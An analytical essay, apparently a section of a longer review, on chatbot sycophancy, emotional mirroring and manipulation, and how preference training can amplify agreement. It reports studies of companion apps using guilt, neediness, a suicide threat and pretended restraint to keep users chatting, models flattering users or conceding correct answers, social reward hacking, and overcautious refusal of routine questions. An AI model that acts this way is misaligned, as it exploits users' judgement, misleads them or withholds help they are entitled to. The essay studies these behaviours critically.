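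Kanwal and Tran accept much of this analysis but think ParetoUD is too cautious to be useful, because doing nothing always satisfies it. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, and that such influence isn't bad in itself. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. The woman might want praise tonight, hope to publish her novel, and think of herself as someone who can take criticism.

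Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change them. One limit caps the total conflict between layers over time, so praise that pleases the woman tonight but spoils her chances of publication counts against the system. Another requires that, at the end of the period, the person doesn't regret what happened too much.

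Both limits can fail if the flattery works well enough. After weeks of it, the woman rates flattery 9, so she may look back and endorse what happened. If she has also stopped caring about criticism and publication, her layers no longer conflict. Kanwal and Tran also want to keep people's beliefs tied to evidence and to set bounds on manipulation, and in a case like hers a developer would have to rely mostly on these requirements. They present their framework as a sketch. To use it, a developer would have to estimate states of mind it can't observe and decide how much conflict or regret to allow.

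### A faithful model with a bad goal

These proposals are for a developer who wants to serve the user. Suppose instead that a company trains its model to make people come back more often. The model learns to remove whatever might make a user hesitate or leave. It has no hidden aims and does what the company asked. Each reply may look harmless, but after a year its users may be worse off.

If alignment means only that a model reliably pursues the goal its developer intended, this model is aligned and the fault lies with the goal. On Gabriel's broader definition, it is misaligned. Under either definition, better methods for making models follow goals would not solve this problem and could make it worse. Researchers who work on those methods can fairly reply that they are still necessary, since a developer who can't make a model follow any goal reliably can't make it serve its users either.

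A developer who chooses a good goal may have to accept some discomfort for users. People sometimes learn from criticism or disappointment they would not have chosen, and a model that avoided every unpleasant moment would deprive them of those lessons. But distress often only does harm, and the model may be unable to tell whether the distress it causes is useful. The developer would also need some authority to let the model cause distress at all.

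### Who may override a user's wish?

Any alternative to satisfying people's preferences can be criticized as paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, discusses who has the standing to define a good life, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. AI companies can decide through training, but they have no mandate from their users and have a commercial interest in the answer. Few people would want a legislature to settle how a chatbot should comfort them, even though it has a mandate. OpenAI has already made one such decision with its rule on emotional reliance, which users can't override.

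Users don't always welcome this kind of protection. Some have protested when developers made their chatbots less warm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found unusually high thumbs-up rates for conversations that risked disempowering users, and allows that people may simply have a robust desire to defer. Too much caution can also make a model useless. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues give the example of "How do I kill a Linux process", a routine question about stopping a computer program that an overcautious model might evade.

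Some proposals try to help people without overruling them. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) suggests treating chatbots as fiduciaries, who, like lawyers, must put their clients' interests first. If a user asks for the best vape, a strict fiduciary might refuse because vaping is unhealthy. The paper argues that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority, so a chatbot could mention the risks and still answer.

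*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) objects even to nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the others. An employer might enrol staff in a retirement plan by default and let them opt out, but those who want to leave have to spend time on the form. The paper proposes that AI systems instead ask questions that help people think. A chatbot could ask the man what he hopes will happen after his brother reads the message. The chatbot can still steer him by choosing which questions to ask, but it leaves him to work out the answers.

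Appealing to considered preferences answers the charge of paternalism more directly. If the woman would, on reflection, rather know the truth about her novel, a chatbot that tells her the truth is acting on her values, not the developer's. Alice even gave her assistant permission in advance to refuse to order her fast food.

This reply is weak because a developer has to guess what a person would want on reflection, and may present its own idea of a good life as the user's deeper wish. The chatbot may also have already changed the person who is reflecting. After weeks of flattery, the woman could think carefully and sincerely conclude that she needs encouragement. To overrule her, the developer would have to declare that one of her other selves has better judgement, which is the difficulty with privileged reward. Alice's earlier permission doesn't fully solve the problem either, because she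 may have had good reasons for changing her mind.

These difficulties are less serious for flattery than for many other cases. Praise for a weak novel pleases its author largely because she believes it, and an honest opinion corrects that belief while leaving her free to do what she likes with the book. Similarly, the chatbot can write the man's angry message without assuring him that he is right. The charge of paternalism is stronger if the chatbot refuses to write the message or ends a conversation he wants to continue. A guess about what he would want on reflection is a weak justification for either.

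A user who knowingly asks for an hour of uncritical encouragement is a harder case, because they have no false belief to correct. They have a good claim to the encouragement. That claim is weaker if months of flattery led them to ask, but the chatbot may have no way to tell.

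## Is mirroring a user's emotions a form of manipulation?

The third step in the critics' argument is that flattery and warmth exploit users. Whether emotional mirroring exploits them depends partly on what counts as manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition even for manipulation between people.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they feel lonely, and it replies, "That must have been hard. You matter, and I'm here for you." Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, audited six chatbots and found phrases like these in Claude's answers. The reply matches the sadness of the message and offers comfort, but it doesn't recommend or request anything.

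*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation by which of four elements they require: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. If people rate comforting replies highly because the replies cheer them up, training rewards the model for changing how they feel, so the reply to the lonely user meets this test. Carroll and colleagues think preference training probably gives models an incentive to win annotators' approval by any means available, including manipulation, unless something else constrains them. But a system may never act on an incentive. The test is also far too broad, since it covers a program that picks maths exercises for pupils and earns its reward by changing what they believe, which it must do to be useful.

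Intent is harder to establish. Without assuming that AI systems are conscious, Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. One way to check is to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the system adapts. It would suggest a plan if the chatbot comforted people only while comfort kept them talking, then tried something else. Comforting them in the same words whatever happened next would look more like a habit picked up in training. A single reply isn't enough to tell which it is. Some philosophers set a lower standard, and count a person as manipulative if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A company that rewarded long conversations without checking why people stayed might meet that standard even if nobody there meant to exploit anyone.

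Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if they know about it but don't agree. The most influential account defines manipulation as "hidden influence", although *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness. A recent version of the hidden-influence account, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), requires that the system covertly steer the user towards an objective that the user can't see.

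The lonely user presumably knows that the reply is meant to comfort them. They may not know that the model learned its wording from other people's ratings, or that the company earns more if they stay. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kind of ignorance makes a reply covert. If not knowing about the training is enough, almost everything a chatbot writes to a layperson is covert. If users only need to know the immediate purpose, the comforting reply is not covert, unless it also serves another aim, such as keeping the user online.

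On one account of harm, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. On this account, a reply that mirrors a user's emotions does no harm if the user feels better and goes to sleep, but it may do some if they talk until four in the morning and stop ringing their friends. Many philosophers don't think manipulation has to be harmful. Some would call making people organ donors unless they opt out a beneficial manipulation.

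Most of these accounts rest on the idea that manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. This idea is hard to apply to some cases, such as graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body. They work on people's emotions and may add no new information, but it isn't obvious that they manipulate anyone. The comforting reply doesn't seem manipulative by this standard, except perhaps for the words "I'm here for you", which could mislead the user about what they are talking to.

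### "Nobody home"

Bhat and Long distinguish emotional plausibility, which is the appearance of understanding, from emotional truth, which is the user's recognition that the system feels nothing. They call it "affective misinformation" when a chatbot provides the first without supporting the second. In their audit, one researcher held ten prompted exchanges with each chatbot. The audit recorded what the chatbots wrote rather than what users came to believe. They also cite a study in which middle-school pupils called ChatGPT "supportive" while acknowledging that it was artificial. A warning that the chatbot is a machine might therefore not change how people feel about it, but someone who feels supported doesn't necessarily hold a false belief.

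Hansen-Staszyński (2025), in *(72) Generative AI characteristics (3)*, part of a draft academic paper, takes a stricter view. He uses "alignment" unusually, to mean the social cues that make a chatbot seem worth talking to, such as empathy, humour and a suitable level of formality. He calls this alignment "performative only" because no one is on the other side of the conversation, and quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who said on American radio in 2024, "There is nobody home." He concludes that people should treat chatbots as inanimate objects and use them only as tools. By his reasoning, the man who was furious with his brother could get help wording his message, but he shouldn't take the chatbot's anger as a sign that anyone was on his side.

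Even if Turkle is right about chatbots, they don't necessarily manipulate people. A novel has no feelings either, yet it can comfort a reader who knows that its characters don't exist. The absence of feeling matters when someone's decision depends on believing the chatbot has feelings, for instance if they stay up because they think it would be sad to see them go. It is also unclear which uses of a chatbot don't count as instrumental. A woman who talks to one to calm down before bed, and knows that it is a program, is arguably using it as a tool.

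The advice may also be hard to follow. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues cite decades of research in which people were polite to computers, or confided in them, then denied it. If these habits are automatic, telling users to drop them makes the people least able to solve the problem responsible for it.

### A relationship with one participant

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that current chatbots have no feelings for their users, but treats this as largely irrelevant. It argues that the relationship is significant because the user perceives it as one. Three things encourage that perception: each side's behaviour affects the other, the partner seems impossible to replace, and earlier conversations influence later ones. A chatbot that remembers its user is therefore more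 likely to seem like a partner than one that doesn't.

Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with a person's goals while taking into account how the system and the person influence each other. Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas that arise within one person and link each to a basic psychological need.

The first conflict is between a person's present and future selves. The woman might want praise tonight, for example, but she hopes to publish her novel. This conflict involves the need for competence, which includes being able to change one's circumstances and not just feel better about them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a system could sometimes make its help slightly harder to get, so that people don't lose abilities they want to keep.

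The second dilemma is how to keep one's choices one's own, which they connect with the need for autonomy. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to. If the man talks to the chatbot every night for a year and comes to despise his brother, he may have thought the matter through, or he may have absorbed a view that the chatbot kept repeating back to him. Researchers don't have a reliable way to tell which happened.

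The third concerns the need to feel connected to other people. A chatbot can relieve loneliness, but someone used to a companion that never disagrees may find compromise harder. Lonely people also tend to become more attached to chatbots, so if the attachment makes them lonelier, it could grow stronger.

Kirk and colleagues call the main danger "social reward hacking". Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend, as the boat-racing program did by going in circles. In the social version, a chatbot uses social cues to get longer conversations, more personal information or higher ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. There must be an incentive and some harm, but the chatbot doesn't have to plan or conceal anything. They think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can at least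 recognise and guard against someone who is deliberately deceiving them. Their argument is theoretical, and they ask for studies of real conversations to test it.

### How closely do companions match their users?

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, measured mirroring in companion apps, which are built to act as a friend or partner. They collected more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots that users posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika, Character.AI and similar apps. One AI model read the text from the images, with about 90% accuracy, and another scored each message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions.

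The chatbots' replies followed the users' moods, echoing joy about three times as strongly as anger. For each extra point of joy in a user's message, the reply contained about 0.33 of a point more joy. The figures were 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger. Over the course of a conversation, users and their chatbots also resembled each other more than randomly matched users and chatbots did. But overall, the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than the users, and more joy and optimism.

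Chu and colleagues go further and say that the chatbots amplify emotions. The first time a user's message in a conversation scored above 0.5 for an emotion, the chatbot's reply expressed more of that emotion than the average chatbot message did. This is evidence that the chatbots match users' emotions, but not that they amplify them, because the replies were compared with other chatbot messages rather than with what the user wrote.

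The scores also don't separate sharing a user's anger from being angry at the user. In one screenshot, a user swears at a chatbot, which "screams in rage" and asks what his problem is. Both messages are angry, but the chatbot's is hardly sympathetic. In another, a user says it's funny to laugh at minorities and the chatbot replies, "I totally agree," which endorses a prejudice regardless of tone. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to post extreme or sensational exchanges, so we can't infer much about ordinary conversations with Replika from either example.

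In their discussion, they call emotional entanglement an "inevitable byproduct" of preference-aligned models, which developers tune to be agreeable and empathetic. Testing this would have required comparing models before and after preference training, which they did not do. A model could also have learned to mirror users' emotions from its pretraining text.

### Refusing to say goodbye

Some of the clearest evidence of manipulation comes from chatbots that don't match the user's mood. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user calmly says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

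The researchers classified an average of 37.4% of the replies on five of the apps as manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.ai at 26.5%. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, sent a prewritten goodbye, and received a manipulative reply or a neutral one. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

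| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Wording in the experiment | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21% | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
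| Hinting at something to come | 16% | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to restrain the user | 13% | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | – | – |
| None (neutral reply) | – | "Goodbye and take care." | 16 seconds | 0.2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could use more than one tactic.

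Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages, as when people wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite. When someone has decided to leave and stays out of politeness, without enjoying it more, their judgement has fairly clearly been exploited. However, even the hint held people for only about a minute and a half, in a paid study where few of them were likely to have anything urgent to do.

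In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the goodbyes, and they rated every tactic as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The needy message and the pretended restraint also made them more inclined to quit the app, but the hint had no significant effect on this. The most effective tactic, the hint, therefore lost the company little goodwill. The pretended restraint is a problem for any definition of manipulation that requires covertness, because nobody could fail to notice it. Carroll and colleagues classify influence that someone notices and rejects as coercion, so a strict covertness test would not count some of the crudest behaviour in the study as manipulation.

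Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found similar behavior in longer relationships. They interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions escalated the emotional intensity of the relationship, asked to be looked after, started arguments and pushed unwanted sexual content. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Companions also attuned closely to the user's point of view, which is nearer to mirroring. The study shows that these things happen but not how often, since it had few participants and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted about their relationships.

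De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, suggests that the needy messages appeal to the user's wish to look after others. When a companion simulates distress, leaving means abandoning someone who seems to need the user, as well as giving up a source of comfort. Hiniker and colleagues quote a woman whose companion would write "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful conversation. She could make it produce a different reply, but felt bad when she did. The goodbye experiment gives this theory little support, since guilt explained none of the effects and the needy message kept people chatting for the shortest time. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to matter less in a single conversation with a stranger, and a longer trial of relationship-seeking models is better suited to detecting it.

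### Training or product design?

Neither study links this conduct to preference training. De Freitas and colleagues emphasise that most of these apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. They leave open whether the replies come from optimisation, developers' instructions to the model or fine-tuning. The absence of such replies on Flourish shows that a companion can work without them. Chen and Hiniker blame designs that serve a profit motive, but interviews and chat histories can't show why a companion wrote what it did. On Character.ai, which advertises millions of user-created characters, some of the clinging may come from whoever wrote the character.

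Hiniker and colleagues define a "relationship-based deceptive pattern" as a design that exploits people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that people serve the product's interests instead of their own. Their examples include general-purpose assistants. ChatGPT told one user that it wished it could "wrap my arms around you right now". Claude added an acknowledgement to an essay, thanking "my human romantic partner". The user took this as a confession of love, and a relationship followed. Many of the commercial motives they describe are based on what a company could do, such as charge extra for a companion that shares secrets. One has firmer support, because a user noticed that arguments quickly used up her free messages, after which she had to pay.

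Training that rewards long conversations could also produce this behavior. Researchers can test whether this happens by training models on users' approval, but not by examining records of finished products.

### Warmth that people want

Defenders of warm chatbots can point out that people often match each other's emotions. A friend who hears bad news doesn't answer in a cheerful voice, and a therapist may reflect a client's sadness before asking about it. Chu and colleagues themselves cite research in which mirroring and mutual understanding help people become close. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI companion can benefit users, and would keep its availability, validation and empathic replies while removing appeals to guilt and simulated distress.

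Taking warmth away also has a downside. In *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI*, a theoretical paper about older adults, Shi (2026) notes that users often experience a safety message as rejection. Advice to ring a friend does little for someone who turned to the chatbot because no friend was awake. Shi also partly supports the critics, arguing that people with few alternatives haven't freely chosen what they prefer, and that an endlessly patient companion may make human company seem like hard work.

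The comparison with friendship is weaker for anger than for sadness. A friend who knows the man's brother will probably get angry only if they think the brother behaved badly, so their anger is some evidence that he did. A chatbot that matches every user's tone would have been just as angry on the brother's behalf if he had written first. If the man takes its anger as a second opinion, the tone has misled him even though the chatbot said nothing false. The lonely user is less likely to be misled this way, because they aren't relying on the chatbot to tell them whether loneliness is sad.

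Critics who call all emotional mirroring manipulative need a definition that requires only an incentive, or one that counts ignorance of the training as covertness. Under the first, the maths program is also manipulative, and under the second, so is nearly everything a chatbot writes. Defenders need a definition on which warmth is acceptable if the user knows its purpose and wants it. That would make the comforting reply acceptable, but not the angry one if the man believes he is hearing an independent view. Kirk and colleagues don't need to settle the definition, because social reward hacking requires only an incentive and harm, but they do need evidence of how months of such conversations affect people.

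## Does training on preferences make models more agreeable?

Critics can blame preference training for agreeable replies only if it makes models more agreeable than they would otherwise be. This requires that people comparing replies favour agreement, and that training passes this tendency on to the model. Most research on this tests whether models agree with a user's stated beliefs, which is easier to check than emotional tone. Researchers can tell that a model has agreed too much when it accepts a wrong answer to a quiz question, but they have no correct answer against which to judge how sad a reply sounds.

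### The first studies

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from users who first introduced themselves as holding a view, for instance on politics or philosophy. Models trained on human feedback tended to pick the answer that matched the user's view. Perez and colleagues suspected that human preferences were responsible, but the test couldn't show the cause.

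Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used more ordinary requests to look for the same behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user said they liked it, and less if the user said they disliked it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

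All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so comparing them couldn't show whether the feedback had made them more agreeable. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 comparisons that crowd workers had made for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well the answer matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the worker's choice from these differences. The model predicted about 71% of choices correctly on comparisons that hadn't been used to fit it.

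No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, so training on this data rewards a model both for agreeing with people and for telling them the truth.

Optimising for these preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Choosing from more answers optimises more strongly for that score without retraining the model. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from Claude 2's training to choose from up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But some kinds of sycophancy, including biased feedback on users' work, increased during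 Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

They also tested 266 common misconceptions, comparing an answer that persuasively agreed with the user against answers that corrected the mistake. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher still, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also generally preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

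This was a demanding test, because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the workers couldn't look anything up. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so some evidently chose the agreeing answer because it convinced them, not because it flattered them. Better-informed workers could correct that error, but asking the same workers to resist flattery would not.

### How training amplifies a preference

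In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) set out mathematically when preference training by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases or reduces agreement. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the false claim and those that don't.

They start from the ideal solution described earlier, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score. It is convenient to write $s$ for $1/\beta$ and call it the optimisation strength, so that a larger $s$ means harder training. If a fraction $p$ of the starting model's answers agree with the user, the trained model agrees with probability

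$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{sr}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over the others. Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. In other words, it increases when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high scores.

Suppose 30 of every 100 answers from the starting model agree with a user's mistake and 70 correct it. Each agreeing answer scores 1, each correction scores 0, and the optimisation strength is 1. Training then multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by $e$, or about 2.72, and leaves the weight of each correction unchanged. The agreeing answers now have a total weight of 81.5 and the corrections 70, so the model agrees about 54% of the time. If corrections score 1 and agreeing answers score 0 instead, the same training reduces agreement to about 14%.

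Training therefore amplifies whichever kind of answer the scores favour, with no built-in tendency to produce flattery, and harder training amplifies it more. At a strength of 2, the first model would agree 76% of the time. It is much harder to train a model to agree with a mistake if it already knows the answer and rarely gives way than if it is unsure. If only 1 in 100 of a model's answers agreed with the mistake before training, a 1-point advantage at strength 1 would raise this to less than 3 in 100.

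In practice, scores vary within each group, so $m_1$ and $m_0$ are hard to judge by eye. With a small amount of training, however, only the average scores matter, and agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections.

Stronger optimisation can reverse this, because $e^{sr}$ gives the most weight to the highest scores. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while one correction in twenty scores 5 and the other corrections score 0. The agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.25, and at a strength of 0.2 training raises agreement from 30% to about 33%. At a strength of 1, agreement falls to about 12%, because the model now mostly gives the corrections that score 5. Strong optimisation could equally increase agreement if a few very persuasive agreeing answers scored highest.

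### Where the advantage comes from

The gap in average scores comes from the choices people made in mixed comparisons, where one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, don't show which kind people prefer.

Shapira and colleagues measure bias by averaging the logarithm of the odds that people choose the agreeing answer in each mixed comparison. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices correctly and the reward model is trained on unlimited data, this average equals the gap in scores. For example, if people choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time in every mixed comparison, the gap is 1, the same as in the case where agreement rose to 54%.

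Even if people choose agreement more often than correction, the reward model may not score it higher on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that it loses 99% of the time. People then choose agreement in about 54% of mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative because the tenth answer loses so often. The reward model will therefore score agreement a little lower than correction on average. If people's choices don't fit the formula, the sign of the gap between the average scores is guaranteed only when the bias is large compared with the reward model's errors.

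People might prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief because agreement seems kinder, because they hold the same belief, or both. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause makes feedback more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They did not test this, but if they are right, a user's thumbs-up is more likely to reward sycophancy than a hired annotator's choice.

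### A penalty for agreement

The same mathematics suggests a correction. During training, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the first example, $m_1$ is $e$ and $m_0$ is 1, so the penalty is 1. This exactly cancels the agreeing answers' advantage, and the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training. In the second example, corrections already score higher than agreeing answers, so the penalty is zero and agreement still falls to 14%.

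Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalty produces the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all models that agree with the user's mistake no more often than the starting model did. The model still learns to prefer clearer and better-written answers among those that agree with the mistake.

The penalty only stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, so a model that agreed with 30% of users' mistakes before training would still do so afterwards. A developer would also need to recognise agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. People often imply their beliefs, and a reply can endorse one by leaving something out. A model in training may also find ways of agreeing that the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single one for all false beliefs,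 which would prevent an increase on average but not on every prompt. They did not train a model with it, although they cite an experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling.

### How often do rewards favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the gap is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and says, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers from a model told to support the user and 64 from the same model told to correct mistakes, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

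The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On the rest, the correcting answers scored higher on average, so training on those prompts should make a model less sycophantic. The proportions were similar for all three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicted the effect of optimisation. They used best-of-N sampling to select the highest-scoring answers from a different model. As they sampled more answers, the selected answer became more likely to agree with the mistake on prompts where the rewards favoured agreement, and less likely to on the other prompts. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the same procedure had opposite effects on the two sets of prompts, as the gap predicted.

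In a before-and-after comparison, a public model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. Sycophancy can increase overall even if corrections are preferred on most prompts, because the strength of each preference matters as well as the number of prompts on each side.

The 30–40% figure is less certain. The instructions that produced the agreeing answers may also have made them more encouraging or confident, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that style. The three reward models had only 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, while companies often use larger ones trained on private data. Some of the "mistakes" are also odd. In one prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is little to correct. The theory assumes perfect training on unlimited data, so it can predict the direction of a change better than its size.

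### A larger look at human choices

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta question whether people favour agreement as much as critics suppose in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They point out that agreement is often right, as when a user correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. They therefore had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In tests, the model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched human reviewers' about 92% of the time.

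They applied the grader to three sets of human comparisons, including HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used. The gap in the table is how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer won | Less agreeable answer won | Overall gap | Gap for correct factual claims | Gap for wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
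|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public using an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. Overall, people only slightly preferred agreement, and often when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that annotators like flattery and models learn it from them.

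The Chatbot Arena figures fit the simple story better. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged wrong, the more agreeable answer led by 23 points. The gap also grew from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank as the stakes rose. Chatbot Arena users were choosing answers for themselves, so the result is consistent with the conjecture that users reward agreement more than hired annotators do. It doesn't confirm the conjecture, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, their participants and the models that wrote the answers.

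A weak preference in the data can also become a strong one in the model. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF workers chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. If that held for every mixed comparison, agreeing answers would have an advantage of about 0.35. Training would then raise agreement from 30% to 38% at a strength of 1, and to 94% at a strength of 10. These figures don't predict how any real model would behave, since the 59% includes many cases where the user was right and real rewards contain much else. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the choices without training a model on them, so the small gaps they found don't show that training would have a small effect.

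They also describe how annotators' sensible choices can have bad results. If most users in a dataset are right, annotators will reward agreement for good reasons. A reward model could still learn that agreement itself is good, and reward it even when users are wrong.

### When models do the judging

A reward model could in principle worsen the problem by rewarding flattery more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this by rewriting answers to exaggerate one fault at a time. For example, the flattering version of an answer about exercise tells the user they are "absolutely right to ask" and have posed an "insightful question". The researchers compared people's choices between the plain and exaggerated versions with those of four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges.

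The reward models clearly overvalued jargon and vagueness, but not flattery. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the models chose it about as often or somewhat less. The models were still poor at predicting which flattering answers people would like. They disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

The three language models acting as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time. A laboratory that replaced its human annotators with such a judge to avoid human weakness for praise could end up with a more sycophantic model. However, the test used only 100 invented queries and models from 2025, and a developer would normally give its judge detailed instructions.

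Those instructions can also cause problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a version of Claude to write grading rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, the researchers then trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that followed the rubric, and another with a rubric that rewarded the opposite quality.

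For all 20 qualities, the model trained to show the quality agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. The rates averaged 39.9% and 36.9%, and the gap grew steadily during training. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6 percentage points. The researchers had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 qualities picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree too much, but not that rubrics usually do. It also means that a developer who simply asks for kindness could produce the result critics worry about, even without annotators who enjoy flattery.

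### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a deployed model becoming more agreeable is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was intended to make ChatGPT's default personality "more intuitive and effective". The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

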